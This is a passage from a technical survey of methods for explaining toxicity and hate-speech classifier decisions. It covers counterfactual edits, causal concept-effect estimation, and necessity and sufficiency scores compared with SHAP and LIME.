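3. Each new version gets a cost of −[p − 0.3 × d]. Here p is the classifier's probability that the version is non-toxic, and d is its distance in meaning from the original, computed as (1 − s)/2 from a similarity score s between the two texts.
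4. The program keeps the cheapest few versions and moves on to further tokens, looking for a version that the classifier accepts.

The factor of 0.3 weights the two aims against each other, so a replacement that raises the probability of "non-toxic" by 0.10 is worth making if it adds less than 0.33 to the distance.

Bhan and colleagues added a refinement for edits that change two or more tokens. They apply Integrated Gradients again, with the original text as the baseline, to see which replacements contributed most to changing the classifier's output, then use the result to repeat the search. In their example, the first pass replaced a swear word with "hell" and unnecessarily changed "you" to "they". Across the test data, the refinement made the edits 0.9 to 4.8 percent closer to the original wording.

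TIGTEC thus uses attribution only to choose which words to try changing. A misleading word score may lead to a longer search or a clumsier edit, but it can't make a false explanation pass as true, because the classifier scores the finished text. The choice of attribution method also made little difference to the results.

Bhan and colleagues compared TIGTEC with three detoxification systems on 1,644 toxic texts. The texts came from a blog about microaggressions, a corpus of offensive posts and DynaHate, a collection of hateful comments that are hard for classifiers to detect. CondBERT finds toxic words with a simple word-based classifier and uses BERT to replace them. MaRCo finds them by comparing a language model trained on toxic text with one trained on harmless text. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole comment.

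The DynaHate results show the pattern. "Meaning kept" is a similarity score between the original and the edit, and "wording kept" is based on how many words must change to turn one into the other. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a ratio below 1 means the edit reads more naturally than the original.

| System | Judged non-toxic | Meaning kept | Wording kept | Perplexity relative to original |
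|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 92.3% | 68.8% | 64.1% | 1.37 |
| MaRCo | 70.2% | 68.4% | 67.8% | 0.70 |
| ParaGeDi | 89.9% | 71.2% | 31.1% | 0.43 |
| TIGTEC | 82.9% | 86.4% | 86.1% | 1.24 |

On the other two datasets, TIGTEC again kept the most meaning and wording, while CondBERT removed the most toxicity. Five people ranked the outputs for 20 texts from each dataset, and they also judged CondBERT's outputs the least toxic on two of the three datasets.

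The 82.9 percent figure comes from a second toxicity classifier, not the one that guided the edits. That is the right test for a detoxifier, whose output should be harmless by any standard, but an explanation only has to lift the flag of the classifier it explains. If an edit lifts that flag and another classifier still flags the text, the edit may have exposed a peculiarity of the first classifier, which an engineer would want to know about.

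A platform that offered an edit with every flag would help honest authors, but it would also help people who want to get hateful posts past the filter. Bhan and colleagues point out that such edits are formally close to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a classifier, and that people could use a detoxifier to work out a platform's rules.

### Four criteria

An edit is valid if the edited text scores below the classifier's threshold. An edit must be valid to explain the flag, and validity is the only criterion that anyone with access to the classifier can check.

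Minimality has two meanings. Martens and Provost call an edit minimal if every part of it is needed. A stricter definition requires that no other valid edit be smaller. A six-word edit can be minimal in the first sense even if a different four-word edit also lifts the flag.

In work on counterfactual edits, "plausibility" means that the new text reads like something a person might write. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word in a different sense, which they contrast with faithfulness, so "naturalness" is a safer term here. Changing the single word "Muslim" to "Tuesday" might lift the flag, but the text's author would learn very little from the classifier's reaction to "I am a Tuesday woman."

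A set of edits is diverse if the edits change different things. Five edits that each replace "Muslim" with the name of a different Christian denomination are not diverse.

The criteria conflict in practice because a minimal edit tends to leave the score just below the threshold, so the edit may not stay valid. For one web page, where the threshold was zero, removing seven words took the score from 0.229 to −0.0016. A slightly stricter threshold or a small update to the classifier could bring the flag back. In the invented example, changing both words lowers the score to a comfortable 0.12, but one of the changes wasn't needed.

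Naturalness also conflicts with minimality. In the DynaHate test, ParaGeDi produced the most natural comments but kept less than a third of the wording, while TIGTEC kept most of it and produced text a little less natural than the original. Better tools may close part of that gap, since Bhan and colleagues attribute some of it to the small language model they used for infilling, which had 66 million parameters.

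Finding more varied explanations of the same decision usually means accepting longer ones. When Martens and Provost limited their search to explanations no longer than the shortest found so far, it returned an average of 12 per page for the linear classifier. Without that limit it returned 25, and the additional explanations were longer.

Bhan and colleagues chose the 0.3 that sets the balance in TIGTEC's cost function. The mathematics does not require that value, and a different one would produce different explanations of the same flag.

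### When the verdict varies from run to run

Validity is harder to define when the same input can give different results. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) met this problem in a related task. They wanted to know which words in a prompt lead a language model to write toxic text. The toxicity classifier is applied only to the model's output, so the explanation is about the language model's behaviour, and the classifier is used to measure how toxic the output is.

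The experiment ran each of the first 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts 100 times through two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller OLMo 2 1B. Most prompts never led to toxic text. For the prompts that led to it most often, a program replaced one word at a time with underscores, generated 100 new continuations and counted the toxic ones. If masking a word brought the count down to 5 in 100, that word counted as an explanation. If too few single words worked, the program tried combinations. It stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

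The explanations averaged only 1.08 words for Llama and 1.15 for OLMo. Some of them may be due to chance. If a prompt leads to toxic text 8 percent of the time and masking a word has no effect, a batch of 100 continuations will still contain five or fewer toxic ones about 18 percent of the time. The program also tests many words, which gives it more chances to find a false effect. Results are therefore unreliable for prompts that began with 6 or 9 toxic continuations in 100. Chance is a very unlikely explanation where a prompt began with 19 and fell to zero.

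The same procedure would suit a moderation model that reasons before giving a verdict and sometimes reaches different verdicts on the same post. One would run the model repeatedly, count how often it flags the post, then look for words that lower that rate when masked. Goethals and colleagues mention language models that make decisions directly as a subject for future work, but they did not test one.

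### Several edits, several stories

In the study, Llama continued one prompt, "Then, and only then, do we suspect that Hillary might just be", with toxic text in 19 of 100 runs. Masking "Hillary" brought the count to zero, which seems to make sense because the name invites political abuse, but masking either "just" or "suspect" did the same. Masking "then," left one toxic continuation, and masking "be" left two.

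All five explanations are valid, and none can be made smaller because each is a single word. But they suggest different accounts of what went wrong. Reporting "Hillary" makes the model look hostile to a politician, while reporting "just" makes it look sensitive to trivial wording. The program stopped at five explanations, so other words might have worked too. Testing the second model, OLMo, did not settle which account is right. OLMo also produced toxic text in 19 runs, and masking "Hillary", "do" or "that" alone was enough to stop it, but "just" appears in its explanations only together with "suspect".

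The underscores may explain part of the effect. A sentence with a blank looks like an exercise, and a language model may continue it differently whichever word is missing. In that case the effect would not come from "just" in particular, and replacing it with "really" would leave the rate near 19 in 100. Goethals and colleagues got similar results with the models' own masking symbols, but those also mark a gap.

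Better replacements would not remove the problem, however, because it also arises with the simplest classifier and with words that clearly affect the result. For one of the web pages in the 2014 study, removing "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" lifts the flag. So does removing "searches", "men", "lesbian", "domain", "and" and "adult". The first list describes a page flagged for nudity, but the second shows that "lesbian" counted towards the verdict of adult content, which is the kind of bias an auditor hopes to find. A tool that returned only the smallest set would have left out the second list.

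The invented post could have the same ambiguity. Suppose that replacing "sick of" with "stuck in" gives a score of 0.45. The platform could then truthfully tell the author that milder language would have avoided the flag, and she could truthfully reply that being Christian would have avoided it too. The explanation depends on which edit is chosen, and the classifier's scores give no reason to prefer either edit.

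The usual reply is to show several edits, which both search methods can produce, so that a reader can see what they have in common. Martens and Provost print three explanations of six words each for a page of erotic fiction. All three contain "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "bdsm" and "adult", and only the sixth word differs ("enter", "erotica" or "kinky"), so it hardly matters which one the publisher sees. The five explanations of the prompt about Hillary have no word in common, so it is risky to base an account on any one of them.

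Even when several edits are shown, somebody has to decide their order, since nobody will read 25 explanations of one decision. Counting which words recur across explanations of many texts is one way to reduce the influence of that choice. Goethals and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on news headlines that led the models to write right-leaning articles. They picked the 20 words that most often explained the slant, relative to each word's frequency, and looked for those words in headlines they had not yet used. OLMo wrote right-leaning articles for 49.8 percent of the headlines richest in those words, against 38.3 percent for a random selection. Replacing the words with synonyms reduced the figure to 31.4 percent. The pattern across many explanations therefore also appeared in new texts, even though single explanations often included uninformative words such as "to" and "says".

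The corresponding test for toxicity gave a much weaker result. New prompts written around five words from the explanations led to toxic text 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for prompts written around five random words from the same toxic prompts. That difference is small given standard deviations of about 14 to 16 percentage points.

Someone who already suspects what caused the flag can avoid having to choose among edits by naming the change in advance. To find out whether a Christian's complaint would have passed, the woman in the traffic jam can skip the search and test a version of her post that changes only the religion.

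## The case for estimating concept effects with a causal graph

A single word conveys the religion of the woman in the traffic jam, so swapping that word is enough. In a longer post, several details might convey it, and a search for a small edit could stop after changing one of them. Concept-effect estimation compares her post with the one she would have written as a Christian, however many words differ.

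People also argue about moderation in terms of concepts. A policy forbids threats and attacks on religious groups, and an auditor may ask whether a classifier treats dialects equally. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) points out that the edited texts used to answer such questions do not depend on the classifier, so a developer can score the same edits with several models and rank the models by, for example, their gender bias.

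### Average and individual effects

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average change in the score when an intervention changes a concept T from the value t to the value t′:

CaCE(T, t, t′) = E[f(X) | do(T = t′)] − E[f(X) | do(T = t)].

The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) is the corresponding change for one existing text x:

ICaCE(x, T, t′) = E[f(X) | x, do(T = t′)] − f(x).

The second formula contains an expectation because a post does not determine exactly what its author would have written in other circumstances. If we assume that the woman would have changed only the word "Muslim", there is one alternative text, and the ICaCE of changing her religion to Christian is 0.34 − 0.81 = −0.47. If the same change did not affect the scores of nine other posts, the average over the ten would be −0.047.

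To estimate the CaCE from a collection of posts, Gat and colleagues compare a Muslim and a Christian version of every post. A post that already mentions one of these groups needs only the other version, while a post that mentions some other religion needs both. The average difference then covers the whole collection, including posts whose writers would rarely have mentioned either group.

### A graph for a moderation task

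Deciding what the alternative post should look like takes a view of how posts come about. Here is an invented graph for a forum where an auditor wants to know how the group that a post mentions affects its score:

- topic → group mentioned
- topic → hostility
- dialect → group mentioned
- group mentioned → hostility
- topic, dialect, group mentioned and hostility → text → score

The topic influences which group is mentioned because threads about terrorism mention Muslims more often than threads about gardening do. Dialect also influences which group is mentioned because people often write about their own communities. The graph has an arrow from group to hostility because some writers turn hostile when they write about a group they dislike.

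Topic and dialect are confounders, since each affects both the group mentioned and other features of the text. Hostility is a mediator, because the choice of group affects the text partly by making the writer more or less hostile. The auditor treats them differently depending on which effect she wants:

| Variable | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | hold fixed | hold fixed |
| Dialect | hold fixed | hold fixed |
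| Hostility | let it change | hold fixed |

The table is based on Pearl's back-door criterion. Under this rule, the auditor blocks every path between the concept and the text that starts with an arrow pointing into the concept, without holding fixed anything the concept influences. That rules out holding fixed a collider, which here means a variable that both the concept and the score affect. Suppose that posts enter a review queue because users report them or because they score highly, and that posts about Muslims attract more reports. An auditor who studies only the queue will find a distorted relationship between group and score, because every post there needed either reports or a high score to get in.

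### Total and direct effects can differ widely

Suppose a classifier scores the post "Muslims are blocking the road again and I hate every one of them" at 0.88. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" while keeping the hatred lowers the score to 0.74, so the direct effect is −0.14. But the writer might have nothing against Christians and would then have written only "Christians are blocking the road again", which scores 0.20. If there is an even chance that the writer would still have been hostile, the expected score is 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.47, and the total effect is −0.41.

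An auditor checking whether the classifier treats group names unequally should use the direct effect, because the total effect includes the writer's prejudice, which a good classifier ought to notice. A platform that wants to predict how many posts it will flag when news coverage shifts from one group to another should use the total effect, because writers' behaviour is part of what it is predicting.

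Gat and colleagues show how to prompt a language model for edits that target either the direct or the total effect. In their example, a patient writes to a doctor about a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. Their graph shows that coughing can cause a sore throat and that an underlying disease links the cough to the loss of taste. For the direct effect of the cough, they asked GPT-4 to make the cough weaker and keep the other two symptoms fixed. For the total effect, they asked it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and added that a cough could affect the throat. In one of the resulting messages, the throat was almost as painful as before, and in another it was only slightly sore.

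Both are possible, so an estimate of the total effect has to average over them in the right proportions. Gat and colleagues warn that a language model may get the proportions wrong. If the model softened the hostile post in nine edits out of ten, when the true chance is one in two, the estimated total effect would be −0.63 instead of −0.41. They suggest reweighting the edits to correct this, but leave the method to future work.

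### Asking a language model for the edit

The most direct of the four main ways to estimate a concept effect is to have a language model write the alternative text. The graph determines which concepts the model should change and which it should keep. To estimate the direct effect in the invented forum, the auditor would ask the model to change the group from Muslims to Christians and keep the topic, the dialect and the degree of hostility. The auditor requests several versions, scores each one and averages the differences, so that the effects of incidental wording partly cancel out.

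This method can change concepts that no single word conveys. Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite a teenager's tweet about feminism so that it seemed to come from a farmer. The new version mentions "ma" rather than a stepmother and sets the incident in the fields. It also opens with "Gosh" instead of "OMG, like", which may make the writer seem older, although only the job was supposed to change.

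Editing texts with a large language model takes time and money. In 2023, ChatGPT took about 2.5 seconds per edit, or about four minutes for 100 texts. Some operators also cannot send users' posts to an outside company.

### Matching with an existing post

Matching avoids generating text by looking for a post that somebody has already written. For the woman in the traffic jam, that would be a Christian's complaint about traffic, in the same dialect and equally free of hostility. The program looks only at posts in which the concept has the new value and picks the one most similar to the original:

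match(x) = argmax over x′ with T = t′ of s(φ(x), φ(x′)).

Here φ turns each text into a list of numbers and s measures how similar two lists are. The choice of φ matters because a general-purpose similarity measure may give a higher score to a text that differs in the wrong respect. Gat and colleagues illustrate this with the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To measure the effect of service, the program should choose a review that praises the food, the atmosphere and the service. A sentence that mentions the lobster and the rude waiter but leaves out the decor looks more similar, but it changes the atmosphere instead of the service.

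They therefore trained φ on four kinds of text for each original. ChatGPT wrote two of them, counterfactuals that change the right concept and counterfactuals that change a wrong one. The other two were real reviews, valid matches that agree with the original on all the confounders and invalid matches that do not. Training pulls the original most strongly towards correct counterfactuals, less strongly towards valid matches, and away from the other two kinds. After training, the program no longer needs the language model, and it found matches for 100 texts in 0.27 seconds.

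Matching compares posts that real people wrote, so the classifier never has to score unnatural text. But the archived posts need labels for the concept, and the archive may not contain a close match. Averaging over ten matches instead of one reduced the error in Gat and colleagues' tests, but the estimate will still be poor if the matches are poor.

### Erasing the concept inside the network

Some methods leave the text unchanged and change the representation, the list of numbers that the encoder passes to the output layer. If the score changes once the representation no longer reveals the religion, the classifier was using that information.

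CausaLM, from 2021, retrains the encoder to remove the concept. An auxiliary classifier learns to predict the religion from the representation, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) cites research showing that this kind of adversarial training does not remove the information completely.

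LEACE, from 2023, needs no retraining. It multiplies the representation X by a matrix P chosen so that the result has zero covariance with the concept Z:

Cov(PX, Z) = 0.

This condition guarantees that no linear predictor can recover the concept from PX better than by always making the same guess. When the concept has two values, the matrix removes a single direction, the one joining the average representation of posts about Muslims to the average for posts about Christians, and changes the rest of the representation as little as possible. Nonlinear predictors, including an encoder's later layers, may still find traces of the religion. Lemberger and Saillenfest describe nonlinear erasure as a largely unsolved problem.

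Erasure also doesn't answer the woman's question. It compares the classifier's output for her post with its output when information about her religion is removed, so it measures how much that information matters overall. It cannot separate the effect of changing "Muslim" to "Christian" from the effect of changing it to "Jewish".

### Building a counterfactual representation

Lemberger and Saillenfest start from the same kind of projection but then put a new value in place of the old one. They split the representation x into x⊥, which contains no linear information about the concept, and x∥, which contains all of it. The procedure is as follows:

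1. Take only the texts in which the concept has the new value z, and fit a linear regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥.
2. For the text to be explained, keep x⊥ as it is.
3. Replace x∥ with the regression's prediction, W(z)x⊥ + b(z).
4. Give the recombined representation to the output layer and compare the score with the original.

For the woman's post, the regression, fitted to posts about Christians, would predict x∥ from the rest of the post's representation.

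Lemberger and Saillenfest prove that the result is the average counterfactual in Pearl's sense for a particular SCM. In that SCM, the concept affects only x∥, the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution for each value of the concept, and all relationships are linear. The proof shows that the method is coherent, but not that a real encoder satisfies these assumptions.

The method takes little compute, handles each value of a concept separately, and works even when the text cannot be sensibly rewritten. In one experiment, a classifier that predicted people's occupations from short online biographies labelled some male interior designers as architects. Changing only the gender in the representation corrected the label. However, nobody can read a counterfactual representation, so a moderator cannot check whether it is reasonable.

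| Method | What the original post is compared with | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model edit | a rewritten post | the classifier's scores and a language model |
| Matching | somebody else's post | the classifier's scores and a labelled archive |
| Erasure | the same representation without the concept | the network itself and labelled posts |
| Counterfactual representation | a representation with the new value | the network itself and labelled posts |

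Gat and colleagues tested edits and matching on restaurant reviews and on tweets that support or oppose a cause. Lemberger and Saillenfest used template sentences, restaurant reviews and biographies. Neither team tested a moderation classifier.

### A theorem about ranking effects correctly

Gat and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for counterfactuals. They propose that any faithful method should at least be order-faithful, meaning that it ranks concept changes in the same order as their true effects. If S is the method's expected result, then for any two changes C₁ and C₂,

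S(C₁) > S(C₂) exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂).

An order-faithful method ranks effects correctly but need not get their sizes right. The ranking takes signs into account, so a change that lowers the score by 0.47 ranks below one that lowers it by 0.19. Their theorem states that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while every method that uses only observed data fails to be order-faithful in some situation.

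The proof of the first claim is short. Let x̃ be the edited text and x* the true structural counterfactual. Gat and colleagues define an approximate counterfactual as one for which

f(x̃) = f(x*) + ε, with E[ε] = 0.

The errors in the score average out to zero, so the average score of the edits equals the average score under the intervention. The method's expected result therefore equals the CaCE, and the ranking must be right.

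For the second claim, they consider any method that works out its answer from an archive listing each text, its score and the value of the concept. Suppose that changing the group from Christian to Muslim (C₁) raises the average score by 0.30, that changing the tone from mild to harsh (C₂) raises it by 0.10, and that the method ranks them correctly. One can then construct a second situation that fools it:

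1. Add a hidden variable C₀ that determines the group. When C₀ is 0, the post always mentions Christians, and when C₀ is 1, it always mentions Muslims.
2. Replace the classifier f with f′ = f + 0.40 × [group is Christian] − 0.40 × [C₀ = 0], where each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The 0.40 is twice the difference between the two effects.
3. In the archive, both statements are always true together or false together. The added terms cancel, every post keeps its old score, and the method gives the same ranking as before.
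4. An intervention that changes the group from Christian to Muslim removes the first 0.40 and leaves C₀ alone. The true effect of the group is now 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, which is below the 0.10 for tone, so the method's ranking is wrong.

(The last step of the proof in Gat and colleagues' appendix contains a sign error. Swapping the signs of the two added terms, as here, corrects it.)

The new classifier takes C₀ as a direct input, which a text classifier cannot do, but the text may still contain signs of C₀. For example, a Christian forum might add a footer to every post. If no post in the archive both has the footer and mentions Muslims, we can't tell from the archive whether the classifier responds to the religion or to the footer. We can find out with one query by editing a post to change the religion and keep the footer.

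### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee for counterfactual methods depends almost entirely on the assumption that E[ε] = 0. Clumsy edits are acceptable if the errors they introduce into the score average out to zero, but not if they consistently push it in one direction. Suppose that changing the religion truly lowers the score by 0.05 and changing the dialect lowers it by 0.10. If the language model also softens the tone whenever it changes the religion, and this lowers the score by another 0.10, the estimates will be −0.15 and −0.10, and religion will wrongly appear to have the larger effect. Generating more edits makes the estimates less variable but doesn't remove this bias. The size of the bias also depends on the classifier, because a softer tone may lower one classifier's score and leave another's unchanged.

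The hidden variable in the proof biases matching just as it biases a comparison of averages, because matching takes its scores from posts already in the archive. A matched post is an approximate counterfactual only if the auditor has labelled every important confounder, whereas an edit can leave unlabelled features, such as the footer, unchanged.

The negative half of the theorem covers only methods that rely on observed data alone, so it does not apply to occlusion, LIME or SHAP, which query the classifier on altered texts. The proof also shows only that a misleading situation exists, not how often one occurs.

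### Graphs that train a detector

In all these methods, the graph describes the world that produced the text. Researchers also use causal graphs to build better hate-speech detectors, and their papers can look like work on explanation. CADET assumes a graph in which a post's context, its author's motivation, its target and its style produce the text. It trains the detector to separate hateful intent from style, so that the detector can recognise hatred expressed without slurs. CCDF, a framework for detecting toxic language, estimates the direct effect of certain words on the verdict and subtracts it.

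These graphs show what the designers want a detector to rely on. To find out whether the finished detector does so, researchers have to change the style of some posts and see how its scores change. CADET's graph also can't explain a flag from Perspective, whose developers trained it differently.

### Learning a graph as the explanation

A graph can also describe the classifier itself, with arrows from the text to the concepts the model detects in it and from those concepts to the verdict. The graph is then the explanation, and researchers have to learn it from the model's behaviour. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* that this use has received no attention, although Marcel Robeer and colleagues learned explanatory graphs for text classifiers in 2023.

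Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have the language model do most of the work of explaining itself, in four phases:

1. The model classifies a set of texts, and its own verdicts replace the dataset's labels.
2. It looks at small batches of texts and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. For each text, it then states which classes each concept supports. A concept survives only if it often supports some classes and not others.
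3. It rewrites each text in a chain of 11 steps, trying at each step to change every concept in turn. The program keeps a rewritten text if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. Otherwise it asks again, up to five times.
4. An algorithm called σ-CG infers the arrows from all the texts together. It allows concepts to influence each other in a circle.

The third phase is necessary because ordinary texts contain too few combinations of concepts. If insults and mentions of Muslims always occur together on a forum, no algorithm could determine from its posts alone which of them leads to the classifier's verdict.

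They applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b on three tasks, none of them moderation. The models diagnosed diseases from invented patient messages, judged film reviews and chose the better of two answers to a question. For the diagnoses, all three models named the symptoms that the dataset's creators had used to generate the messages, but the arrows in their causal graphs differed. On the other tasks, the concepts differed too. An operator choosing between two moderation models with similar accuracy would want to know about such differences, if they are real.

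Nobody knows the true graph, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether the concepts with arrows into the verdict predict it better than other sets of concepts do. Those concepts predicted it better in all nine combinations of model and task, by 2 to 8 percentage points on average. The comparison is lenient because some of the other sets leave out most of the concepts. For the diagnoses, the concepts with arrows predicted the model's verdict 63 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among three diseases, so much of the model's behaviour remained unexplained. A concept can also predict a verdict without causing it. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the same model labels the concepts, writes the edits and checks them, and that its mistakes can carry through to the graph.

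### The objection that the graph is a guess

Estimating an effect requires drawing a causal graph first, and two competent people may draw it differently. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen, using image classifiers that judge the age and attractiveness of celebrities. Software found which features of the photographs went together, and a language model or the researchers decided which way each arrow should point. One arrow ran from gender to smiling. The researchers defend it by arguing that social expectations may lead women and men to smile differently, but they admit that the pattern could instead come from how someone selected the photographs, in which case the graph should not include the arrow.

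Gat and colleagues reply that every causal estimate needs such assumptions, with or without a graph. Swapping one word and changing nothing else assumes that the author would have kept the rest of the sentence, and comparing average scores assumes that there are no confounders. A graph makes these assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them. Bjøru and colleagues add that the graph determines how to interpret the result, so a reader who knows the graph knows which effect was estimated.

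Researchers can also test how much the assumptions matter. Bjøru and colleagues estimated how likely makeup would be to change the verdict for young women without makeup whom the classifier had rated unattractive. With a full set of equations, the probability was 0.410. When they fixed only the graph and allowed every set of equations that fitted the data, it lay between 0.401 and 0.442. When they removed the arrows between the concepts, it fell to 0.353, because makeup could no longer affect how the nose and eyebrows looked. The choice of equations therefore mattered less here than the choice of graph, and the interval does not account for errors in the graph. The graph mattered less for the effect of age on the age classifier, where the probability was 0.972 with the arrows and 0.966 without them.

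For the hostile post about the blocked road, two auditors who disagree about whether the group influences the writer's hostility can report both numbers, −0.14 and −0.41. If they want only the direct effect, they don't have to settle the dispute, because the edit holds every other concept fixed regardless of the direction of the arrows between them. They still have to agree on a list of concepts. If they leave out dialect, the language model may tidy up the writer's slang while it changes the religion, and the estimate will combine the effects of both changes.

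## Do word scores predict what happens when the text changes?

Editing posts is laborious, while a tool like SHAP can score every word at once. If a word's score predicted how the classifier responds when the word changes, auditors could skip most of the editing. Hate-speech classifiers are a good test case because they are known to flag harmless sentences that merely mention a group. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw built a synthetic test set to measure how toxicity classifiers respond to common identity terms. They also used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to show how imbalances in training data lead to this bias. For example, if most of the training comments that mention a group are abusive, the classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse.

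An engineer should be able to spot this fault from a good explanation of a correct flag. If a classifier rightly flags a hateful sentence about Muslims, the score for "Muslims" should indicate whether the classifier would also flag "I live with two Muslims."

### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır and colleagues argue that a single importance score is ambiguous. It could mean that the flag disappears when the word changes, or that the flag stays for as long as the word does. They therefore give each word two scores, based on Pearl's work on causation. Let f be 1 if the classifier flags a text and 0 if it doesn't, let c be a text similar to the original, and let a′ be a replacement for the word a. Then

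necessity of a = P( f(c with a changed to a′) = 0 | c contains a and f(c) = 1 ),

sufficiency of a = P( f(c with a′ changed to a) = 1 | c contains a′ and f(c) = 0 ).

A word's necessity is the share of similar flagged texts containing the word that lose the flag when it is changed. Its sufficiency is the share of similar unflagged texts without the word that become flagged when it is added.

For a perfect hate-speech classifier, the word "women" in "I hate women" would have high necessity, because changing it can make the sentence harmless, as in "I hate oranges". It would also have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not in itself hate speech.

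In the invented complaint about traffic, both versions with "Muslim" score above the threshold of 0.50 (0.81 and 0.62), and both versions with "Christian" score below it (0.34 and 0.12). Changing the religion always changes the verdict, so "Muslim" has a necessity and sufficiency of 1. "Sick" has a necessity and sufficiency of 0, because replacing it with "tired" doesn't remove the flag from the "Muslim" version, and replacing "tired" with "sick" doesn't get the "Christian" version flagged. Yet the Shapley value of "sick" is 0.205, which correctly describes the word's share of the score but could mislead a reader into thinking that milder wording would remove the flag.

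### How Balkır and colleagues estimate the two scores

Real posts have too many similar texts to examine one by one, and each word has many possible replacements. Balkır and colleagues have a language model write the replacements:

1. Hide a random group of words in the sentence.
2. Have the language model fill each gap with one to seven tokens.
3. For a word's necessity, use the versions in which that word was among those replaced, and measure how often the flag disappears. A version with k replaced words gets a weight proportional to 1/k.
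4. For its sufficiency, use the versions in which the word survived while others changed, and measure how often the flag remains, relative to a baseline. In a sentence of n words, the weight is 1/(n − k), so versions in which little else survived count most.

Balkır and colleagues filled the gaps with GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on 130,430 neutral texts from Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit and news sites. BERT, the more obvious choice, guesses hidden words correctly about half the time, so it would often replace a predictable word with the same word and make it look unimportant, whatever its real effect. The neutral training keeps hateful text from forming around an identity term. It also matters for necessity, because if the replacement for "women" were an insult, the text would stay flagged and "women" would wrongly seem unnecessary.

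### Six classifiers and two groups

The test sentences came from *HateCheck*, a suite that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created because average accuracy on a test set can hide specific weaknesses. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed people from civil society groups to define 29 functions that a hate-speech classifier should perform, then wrote and validated test sentences for each.

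Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets of posts, Founta and Davidson from Twitter and Vidgen from Reddit. For each dataset, they trained one classifier to detect hate speech and another to detect abuse in general. They took 120 explicitly hateful sentences about women or Muslims, such as "I hate women", and computed the necessity and sufficiency of the identity term in the sentences that each classifier correctly flagged. They then ran the classifiers on 90 neutral or friendly sentences, half about each group, and counted the false alarms.

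The Founta hate classifier shows the expected pattern. Average sufficiency was 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims", and the classifier flagged 2 percent of the harmless sentences about women and 78 percent of those about Muslims. Necessity was similar for the two words, at 0.82 and 0.89, so an auditor who checked only whether changing the word removed the flag would have missed the difference.

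SHAP values did not reflect a comparable difference between two abuse classifiers. The Founta classifier flagged 78 percent of harmless sentences about Muslims and the Davidson classifier flagged 22 percent, but their average SHAP values for "Muslims" were nearly the same, at 0.39 and 0.37. Their sufficiency scores were far apart, at 0.82 and 0.41.

Two cases might have been chosen because they looked striking, so it is worth checking all twelve combinations of classifier and group.

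| Classifier | Group | False alarms | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta hate | women | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.018 |
| Founta abuse | women | 0.02 | 0.34 | −0.07 | 0.011 |
| Davidson hate | women | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.021 |
| Davidson abuse | Muslims | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 |
| Davidson abuse | women | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.001 |
| Vidgen hate | women | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.012 |
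| Vidgen abuse | women | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.045 |
| Founta hate | Muslims | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 |
| Founta abuse | Muslims | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 |
| Davidson hate | Muslims | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 |
| Vidgen hate | Muslims | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 |
| Vidgen abuse | Muslims | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 |

Balkır and colleagues do not report rank correlations, so the four given here are our own calculations from these averages. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the false-alarm rate is 0.98 for sufficiency, 0.79 for SHAP, 0.60 for LIME and 0.51 for necessity. The claim that sufficiency predicts false alarms better therefore holds for the whole set, although SHAP does better than the selected examples suggest.

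SHAP does poorly mostly on the results for Muslims. When only the six classifiers' results for women are ranked, SHAP and sufficiency both score 0.88. For Muslims, sufficiency scores 0.92, LIME 0.89 and SHAP only 0.52. However, LIME's values are not comparable between the two groups. It gives "Muslims" a slightly negative value for the Davidson hate classifier, which flags most harmless sentences about Muslims, and "women" a positive value for the Founta hate classifier, which flags hardly any harmless sentences about women. Six results per group are too few to tell which method would be best for a third group.

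### What low necessity reveals

Balkır and colleagues also expected low necessity scores to reveal the opposite fault, in which a classifier reacts to hostile language regardless of its target. They tested this on abuse of people not targeted as members of a protected group and abuse of objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower."

The classifiers with the lowest and highest necessity scores fit the prediction. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both identity terms (0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims") and flagged 37 percent of the sentences about objects. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest (0.96 and 0.97) and flagged none of them. The relationship is less consistent for the classifiers in between. For example, the Davidson hate classifier's necessity for "women" was only 0.58, yet it flagged just 2 percent of the sentences about objects.

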